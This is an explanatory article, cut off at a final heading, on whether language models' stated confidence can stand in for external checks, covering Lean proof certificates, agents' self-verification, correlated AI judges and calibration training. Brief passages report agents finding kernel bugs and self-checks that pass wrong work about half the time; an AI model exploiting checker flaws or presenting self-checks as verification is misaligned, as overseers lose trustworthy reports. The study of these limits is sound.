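# Can a language model's self-reported confidence substitute for external verification?

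## What would it mean for confidence to replace a check?

A language model's self-reported confidence is its own estimate of how likely one of its answers is to be right. The model may state this estimate, as in "I am 90% sure", or researchers may compute it from the probabilities and other numbers the model generates while it works. Because language models produce answers much faster than people can check them, a good estimate could help users decide which answers to check first, and perhaps which to accept without a check.

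External verification means checking an answer by a procedure whose result does not depend on the answering model's judgement. The verifiable region is the set of questions whose answers people can check this way with a reasonable amount of time, effort and money. A model's confidence is not external verification, because it comes from the same system as the answer. It can substitute for a check only if it is accurate enough that independence is not needed.

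### A proof that did not need the model's word

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major open problem in optimization. The conjecture is about polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The distance between two corners of a polyhedron is the fewest edges that lead from one to the other, and the polyhedron's diameter is the largest such distance. According to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), the conjecture held that a single polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides bounds the diameter of every polyhedron. Kalai had put the problem to an open online collaboration in 2010, but the collaboration did not settle it.

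In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, a post from the week of the release, Sophie Huiberts wrote that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and some had expected it to be false, but most would not have bet either way. Huiberts works on these problems but had not looked at the proof. "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim", Huiberts wrote.

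Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can check. A Lean file holds a formal statement and a formal proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how a small program, the kernel, has to pass every proof before anyone treats it as established. The kernel takes no confidence score as input, so its verdict would have been the same whether the model was 99% or 30% sure of its disproof. Huiberts's post also includes a figure that, unlike the theorem, is supported only by a model's statement. The smallest shape in the construction is said to exist in dimension 10^(10^19), which Huiberts introduces with the words "the robot tells me".

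Lean can certify that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody meant, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. That mistake would do no harm, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

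Kernels can also have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. As a safeguard, Lean users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, as De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both con-leche and that proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. So a language model can write a checker without making it less independent, because independence depends on what determines the verdict when the checker runs.

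### Where the verifiable region ends

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the available information determines the answer. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code are "fully verifiable". Factual questions and medical diagnoses are "ideally verifiable", because missing information could in principle settle them. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable", because correctness depends on the reader. The scheme is useful, but it leaves out the resources that checking requires, which considerably affect which tasks can be verified in practice.

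In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong regardless of taste, yet *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean certificates for only 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for frontier mathematics. According to Xena, the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and none came with Lean code. Even where Lean code exists, it may certify something smaller than the paper's claim. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Even within a single batch from one developer, therefore, some results were verifiable and others were not.

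### Which checkers are independent?

Checks vary in how independent they are of the model, and a proof checker is the most independent. A test suite written by someone else is also independent, but it is incomplete because it tries only finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured this difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An adversarial auditor took patches that had passed every hidden test and wrote new tests to distinguish them from the known correct fix. The audit overturned the passing verdict for 26.8% of the patches.

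Much of the independence goes when the model writes the tests itself. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten AI agents through command-line tasks, froze each agent's first complete solution and ran the official evaluator on it. The agents checked their own work in 99.53% of cases. When such a check reported an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and of the solutions that passed, only 51.52% were correct. A failure is good evidence and a pass is close to a coin toss. (It is still worth something: these averages imply that only about three in ten of the first solutions were right to begin with.)

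An experiment ranks near an outside test suite because an instrument's reading does not depend on the model's opinion, although the check becomes less independent if the model also chose what to measure and interprets the result. A human expert ranks somewhat lower, since a fluent argument can sway a reader, and experts get tired or skip details. They still catch things that automated judges miss. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small audit in which one model graded another's biographical claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. People who reread those claims reversed 15 of the verdicts.

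Another language model is the weakest checker that could still arguably count as external. The answering model doesn't produce the verdict, but the two models may have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the solver and checker came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself.

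Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting each of five open-weight models in two different ways. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were individually far more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much the same with a panel from seven model families, which did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

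### The confidence signals

Signals that come from the answering model alone rank below all of these checkers. Suppose a user asks the model how many Grand Slam singles titles the tennis player Jimmy Connors won, and it answers "eight".

Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model writes for its own answer, such as "90%", and getting it requires only the chat window. Token probability comes from the computation that produces the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is "eight", the probability of "eight" can serve as a confidence score. That score depends on the wording as much as the claim, because some of the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer, such as "8" and "he won eight".

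P(True) avoids part of that problem. The researcher shows the model the question and the fixed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they had the model write P(True) as a number in a second call. They also measured agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. With three repeats, this score is coarse because it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

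Probes draw most directly on a model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, using statements already labelled true or false. It then scores new statements, with mixed success on material unlike its training set. Unlike verbalized confidence, this does not require the model to report anything. But the score still depends on the answering model's own state, so if that state encodes a mistake, the probe has no other information that could reveal it.

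### Calibrated, or able to tell right from wrong?

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared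 difference between stated confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

The table compares three invented models that give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but state different levels of confidence. The ECE calculation groups answers with identical confidence.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
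| 1 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the case of Model A to distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A states 60% every time and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no hint as to which four answers are wrong. Model B is equally well calibrated, and its scores are somewhat informative, since four of its five 80% answers are right, against two of its five 40%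 answers. (Its AUROC of 0.71 is plausible, as published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.) Model C is badly overconfident but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Its Brier score is still worse than that of Model A, which doesn't separate them at all. None of these measures is enough on its own to judge whether a confidence score is good.

All three measures also depend on an answer key, and answer keys contain errors. The Connors question comes from TriviaQA, a standard question set, whose key gives ten titles when the correct number is eight. A model that answered "eight" with high confidence would have looked overconfident until Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand. After their corrections and the removal of one disputed question, one model's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

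### A sincere report can be false

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the model represents as correct. The two usually go together, but a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it honestly, and a model trying to deceive may give a true answer because its own information is wrong.

Yona and colleagues want models to be honest about their uncertainty in roughly this sense, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that this is achievable in principle because it depends only on the model's internal state, and they call the errors that remain "honest mistakes". Such mistakes are not rare. One model got nine questions wrong in the Meyer test, and it gave the same wrong answer to four of them in all three repeats. By that standard, it could honestly have said it was confident in those four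 answers.

Good calibration also doesn't prove honesty. Suppose Model A internally rates some of its answers at 95% and others at 10%, but writes 60% each time. Its ECE is still zero as long as 60% of its answers are correct.

### Three uses of a confidence score

How good a confidence score has to be depends on how people use it, and the least demanding use is deciding what to check first. Suppose a reviewer has time to check four of the ten answers and starts with the lowest scores. On average, the reviewer will find 1.6 of the four errors with Model A, which is no better than picking at random, 2.4 with Model B, and all four with Model C. Model C's overconfidence does no harm here because only the order of the scores matters. The reviewer still uses external verification to judge each answer checked. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to allocate checking effort, not as a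 guarantee of truth.

Accepting individual answers without checking them requires more. Someone who accepts everything Model B rates at 80% gets five answers, one of them wrong, and no stricter threshold would remove that error without rejecting all ten answers. A threshold between 80% and 90% would separate Model C's true answers from its false ones, but a user could not tell this from the ratings alone, because the answers Model C rates at 80% are all false. Someone has to verify a sample externally to find that threshold, and then trust that new questions will resemble the sample.

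If confidence replaces the checker entirely, not even a sample of answers is checked. Confidence then becomes the standard of correctness, for example when developers train a model by rewarding high-confidence answers, or when they rely on its confidence for questions that can't be verified. Model C's users could not discover that its answers are never right when it reports 80% confidence, and a misconception stated with high confidence would count as a right answer.

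## How well does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

Real models give many answers the same score, like the invented Model A in the last section, and set their scores too high, like Model C. How bad this looks depends on the questions. A model that writes 95% for everything seems well calibrated on questions it gets right 95% of the time and badly overconfident on questions it gets right 30% of the time. Much of the disagreement among studies of stated confidence comes from which questions the researchers asked, and much of the rest comes from how they asked them.

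### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) while testing Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Most of these models had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy. Both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

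For open questions, the model first wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct, called P(True). These estimates were well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples and less so without them. The examples mainly corrected the level of the estimates and had less effect on AUROC. The estimates also improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

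Further training of commercial chatbots usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer. This encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer, even if several answers are plausible. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models could state a better probability in words. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, better than the 0.078 for agreement among ten samples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its ECE was 0.350. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered that to 0.198.

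Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were more pessimistic after testing five models on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, law, sports and other subjects. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627, while GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC barely above chance. In one test, GPT-4 behaved much like Model A. Prompted to reason step by step, it solved 93.6% of a set of grade-school math problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer, which gave it an ECE of only 0.064.

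Xiong and colleagues got better results from agreement between sampled answers than Tian and colleagues did. Across five question sets, GPT-3.5's average AUROC was 0.564 with stated confidence and 0.730 with agreement over five samples. On the math problems alone, it was 0.548 with stated confidence and 0.927 with agreement.

### Hard exams and easy trivia

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. It measured confidence by token probability, by a number the model stated, and by hedging words such as "probably", which a second model converted into a score. Hedging words did best, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Part of that advantage may come from the second model's scoring. When small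 models ignored the instructions, the second model tended to score their replies as uncertain, and many of those replies were wrong.

Larger models generally had better confidence scores, although the gains leveled off, and an accurate model could still be poorly calibrated, as GPT-4.1 was. Across the 80 models, calibration (measured by ECE) and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC) were almost uncorrelated for hedging words, so choosing a model for the first would not have ensured the second. AUROC was over 10% higher in subjects such as math and physics than in subjects such as law and history.

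The most extreme overconfidence comes from small models on the same exam. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions with several prompts each. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they assigned to the option they chose. Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.085 based on its token probabilities and 0.625 based on its stated confidence. On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

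These figures come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answering questions far too hard for them, so they are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. Meyer and colleagues tested two much stronger models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on much easier questions. After corrections to the answer key, DeepSeek had answered 90 of 99 TriviaQA questions correctly and Sonnet had answered 91.

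| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), asked in a second call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

The AUROC values for verbalized confidence are far higher than GPT-4's average of 0.627 in 2023, but they are based on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. One more error by DeepSeek, stated with more confidence than any of its right answers, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to 0.86. The low ECE is not clearly progress either, since GPT-4 had already reached an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA three years earlier, though with somewhat different scoring.

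P(True) had its own problem with DeepSeek, which was underconfident. Its average rating was 78%, while 91% of its answers were right.

The result was weaker for longer texts. In Meyer and colleagues' biography audit, DeepSeek stated its confidence in each of 100 claims, 88 of which could be settled using Wikipedia. The AUROC was 0.884, but DeepSeek's average confidence in the five false claims was still 83%, and its confidence in one of them was at least 90%.

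DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest commercial models in any of these tests, but they were tested on only 99 trivia questions. That is weak evidence for judging them, and even weaker for predicting how larger models would do on hard, unfamiliar problems.

### The same answer with a different score

A confidence score depends partly on the wording of the request, when it should depend only on the answer. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its P(True) again with two other prompts. One reworded the request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. They then counted how many answers crossed 0.8, a threshold a user might set for accepting answers.

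For DeepSeek, nine of the 99 answers crossed the threshold with the reworded prompt and four with the reversed one. For Sonnet, the counts were four and six. These shares range from 4% to 9%. DeepSeek made only nine errors, so a seemingly harmless edit to the prompt changed the treatment of as many answers as the model got wrong. The reworded prompt raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927, so neither it nor the original prompt was better for both models.

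Token probabilities are no more stable. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token-probability score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

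The ranking of answers by token probability changed too. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it was the better signal in the first comparison but not in the second. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better signal changed by a margin too large to be noise. This probably explains some of the conflicting results in earlier comparisons, because researchers have read token probabilities in different places and have not always reported where.

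In a second experiment, Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen and had the models state their confidence in each. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given. Confidence in the correct answer was higher in about a third of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 0.114, so the form of the answer had a larger effect on that dataset than correctness did across all four.

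The models also favored their own mistakes slightly over other models' mistakes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related bias, in which a chat model gives an answer a lower confidence rating if the prompt presents it as the user's and not as the model's own. Because of these biases, a confidence threshold that works for a model's own answers may not work for a colleague's draft or another model's output.

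Grading mistakes can also look like overconfidence, as with the Connors question. Even with a correct answer key, Meyer and colleagues' automatic grader rejected "Hazell" because the key listed "James Hazell".

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a much bigger grading failure. Their grader read only the first character of each reply, which worked until they prompted the models to reason before answering. Measured accuracy on one benchmark then fell from an average of 80% to 14%, because replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers extracted the final answers from the same replies, accuracy returned to between 76% and 81%. Without this correction, the models would have appeared severely overconfident even though they were mostly right.

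### Mistakes that every sample repeats

A model that has learned something false can repeat it indefinitely, so agreement between its answers doesn't prove they are right, even though a model that is guessing should answer differently each time. DeepSeek made four errors in every repeat, as mentioned in the last section, and Sonnet made two of its eight errors every time. The repeated errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

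These repeated errors limit the AUROC that agreement can reach. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts half in the AUROC. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were of this kind, so its highest possible AUROC was (4 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 9, or about 0.78. Its actual AUROC was 0.765, so the repeated errors account for nearly all of its shortfall from a perfect 1. Sonnet's AUROC was 0.790 and its highest possible value was 0.875, so the further samples must also have failed to match some of its right answers.

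This helps explain why agreement did so well on GPT-3.5's arithmetic in 2023 and so poorly on trivia in 2026. A model that slips in a calculation tends to get a different wrong number each time, so its answers disagree, whereas a model with a false belief about a boxer gives the same name each time. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a single method, which gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of 0.927 on math problems and 0.656 on law questions. They also found that gains flattened out as they increased the number of samples to 13. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but no new information about whether that answer is true.

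Combining the signals did not reliably help either. Meyer and colleagues took the average of agreement and stated confidence, which raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926. Neither change was statistically significant.

### What post-training does to calibration

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through post-training. Studies disagree about how this affects stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, the instruction-tuned versions were worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for the base versions. But Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC at every size of Qwen3 they tested.

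The two studies used different questions and prompts, and Tao and colleagues had base versions for only one model family, so Zhang and colleagues' result is the better guide to post-training in general, though it doesn't show that post-training must worsen calibration. One plausible cause of the harm is the reward models used in RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that these models often favor confident responses whether or not they are correct, which teaches the assistant to sound sure.

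Training for reasoning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a different reward. The model works on problems with known answers and gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B on competition math during this training. Accuracy improved, but the model became almost equally confident in all its answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

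Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and also tested it on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
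| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's scores are what we would expect if it always stated 100% confidence. ECE would then equal the error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets, and AUROC would be 0.50. ECE on HotpotQA still improved, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got more answers right. But its stated confidence, which had been slightly informative about whether an answer was right, no longer was. On the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE got worse.

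Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that reasoning improves confidence scores. Across the models they examined closely, it cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. In reasoning mode, the model writes out its working before it states a confidence, and the working may reveal doubts. The results are compatible because switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on or off tests something different from training a model to reason, and training on correctness alone can still raise stated confidence.

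*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds that the usefulness of a confidence signal depends on when it is measured. On math problems, the confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning was uninformative early in their reasoning but became more informative after they had committed to an approach. Weighting answers by this later signal beat a simple majority vote by 6.1 percentage points. So a model's confidence can still help identify its better attempts even after the model has become overconfident.

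### Training a model to state better numbers

The remedy is to make the training reward depend on the confidence the model states. The Brier score suits this purpose because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model writes 100%, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. If it writes 60%, the penalty is 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.24, which is the lowest possible. In general, if the true probability is p and the model writes q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the model can lower its penalty only by moving q toward p.

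*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this rule to models that write their confidence as text. Before writing a number, the model assigns a probability wᵢ to each whole number i from 0 to 100. The training loss is the sum of wᵢ(y − i/100)² over all these numbers, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the loss multiplies the probability of writing "90" by 0.81 and the probability of writing "10" by only 0.01. Training therefore shifts the model toward lower numbers after wrong answers and higher numbers after right ones.

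With 2,000 training examples from HotpotQA, the method cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on that set from 0.480 to 0.041. Averaged over HotpotQA and four sets the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, ECE fell from 0.377 to 0.196, but AUROC rose only from 0.543 to 0.574. The model's confidence was lower overall but not much better at separating its false answers from its correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA after training.

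Damani and colleagues used the Brier score during reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that result. A calibrated model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p², so answers more likely to be right always get a higher average reward, and the model can't gain by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence. It can gain that way under a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then gets about −0.19 on average, while one that is certain to be wrong gets 0.

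As the last row of the table shows, the combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy there by about one percentage point. Compared with training for correctness alone, it more than halved the ECE on the other sets, to 0.21. That is still a large error for anyone who wants to take the stated confidence literally. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a larger drop in accuracy when existing calibration methods were used to improve Qwen3-8B's calibration.

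Newer methods vary what the model states and when. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate before reasoning whether it can solve the question at all, and afterward whether its particular answer is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors that remained after calibration training had low stated confidence, which is where a reviewer would look first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a difficulty with the reinforcement learning approach. The model learns from confidence values it generates itself, so if it almost never writes 30%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so.

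All of these Brier-type methods depend on external verification, because the value y in the loss comes from checking the training answers against an answer key. ConfTuner needs no "ground-truth confidence scores", as Li and colleagues emphasize, but its training still requires knowing which of the 2,000 answers were right. The trained number is a forecast of what the checker would find, learned from answers already checked.

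The same is true of a method that at first seems to need only the model's own samples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. Cacioli describes these targets as coming from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an external source of truth. But counting correct answers requires an answer key, which measuring agreement between answers would not. The use of a key also explains why the ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out questions, which would be very surprising for a score based on agreement alone.

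Cacioli's first, pre-registered attempt failed because the training data included only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second, exploratory run added the questions the model got wrong, and AUROC rose to 0.774. However, accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model gave almost no confidence ratings other than 5% and 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22.3% of those it rated at 5%.

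## How many answers could be accepted on confidence alone?

Nearly a quarter of the answers that Cacioli's retrained Gemma model rated at 95% confidence were wrong. A stricter threshold would not help, because the model almost never gave a higher rating.

Selective acceptance means accepting answers above a confidence threshold and checking the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the result with two numbers: coverage, the share of all answers that are accepted, and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, also lowers risk. How much coverage a user has to give up depends mainly on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

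### The price of fewer errors

The usual AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions comes from a review of published values by Yona and colleagues. One large comparison found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. These models are now old, but the range is a reasonable starting point.

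A simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, tested what different AUROC values mean for a user. Right answers tended to get high confidence scores and wrong answers low ones, with a large overlap modeled on real confidence data. The scores were then adjusted until calibration was almost perfect, so that the overlap was the only remaining problem. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate among accepted answers from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. That loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

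According to the paper's appendix, the 5% is the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the number of all questions, including those whose answers the user rejects. So the error rate among accepted answers is higher than 5%. The table applies the three results to 1,000 answers, 750 of which are right.

| AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Answers left to check |
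|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 12% | 590 |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 8% | 410 |
| 0.95 | 713 or more | 50 | 7% or less | 237 or fewer |

If a reviewer checks and corrects all 590 remaining answers, the full set of 1,000 ends up with 50 errors, or 5%. A reviewer who picked answers at random would need to check 800 to reach the same error rate, so even the weakest of these scores reduces the number of checks by about a quarter, and a score with an AUROC of 0.85 reduces it by about half. But for someone who relies on a single accepted answer, the chance that it is wrong is 12%.

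Getting the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% would mean rejecting far more right answers. With the simulation's score distributions, the user would have to set the threshold so high that about 97% of the right answers fell below it. Of 1,000 answers, the user could accept about 20 right ones and one wrong one.

That result depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong answers among the highest scores, which AUROC doesn't determine. Suppose instead that 42% of the right answers scored above every wrong answer, and that the scores of all the others were random. The AUROC would again be 0.71, but the user could accept 315 right answers and no wrong ones. The user therefore can't tell from AUROC alone how many answers are safe to accept.

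*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) makes the same point with small models. On a set of school science questions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 46% of its most confident half of answers wrong when confidence was measured by average token probability, and 32% wrong when the model judged its own answers in a second step. The second step also raised the share of answers a user could accept at a 10% error rate from 0.2% to 9.6%, but that still leaves about nine in ten to check. On TruthfulQA, the second step helped less. With 80% of the answers accepted, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's error rate from 44% to 40%, and a different token-probability score lowered it further.

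### Why easy trivia does not settle the matter

Meyer and colleagues measured AUROC values of about 0.95 on TriviaQA, high enough that relying on confidence alone has almost no downside. But these values are based on a small number of errors, and there are two other reasons not to expect the same result elsewhere.

The questions are mostly about well-known facts. Yona and colleagues argue that testing models on such questions can hide how often they get rare facts wrong, such as which American TV station first showed a Canadian reality series. They also plotted leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions. Most of the models answered nearly every question and made many mistakes. Those that were right more often when they answered also declined many more questions, and no model combined high accuracy with few refusals.

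The other reason is the error rate before any answers are rejected. DeepSeek got only 9% of the trivia questions wrong. If 9% of the simulated answers were wrong instead of 25%, with the same score distributions (AUROC 0.71), getting the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% would mean rejecting about 35% of the right answers instead of 97%. Selective acceptance thus works best where the model makes few mistakes. A threshold that looks safe on easy questions can fail on hard ones, even if the scores separate right from wrong answers equally well on both.

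### Hedging instead of discarding

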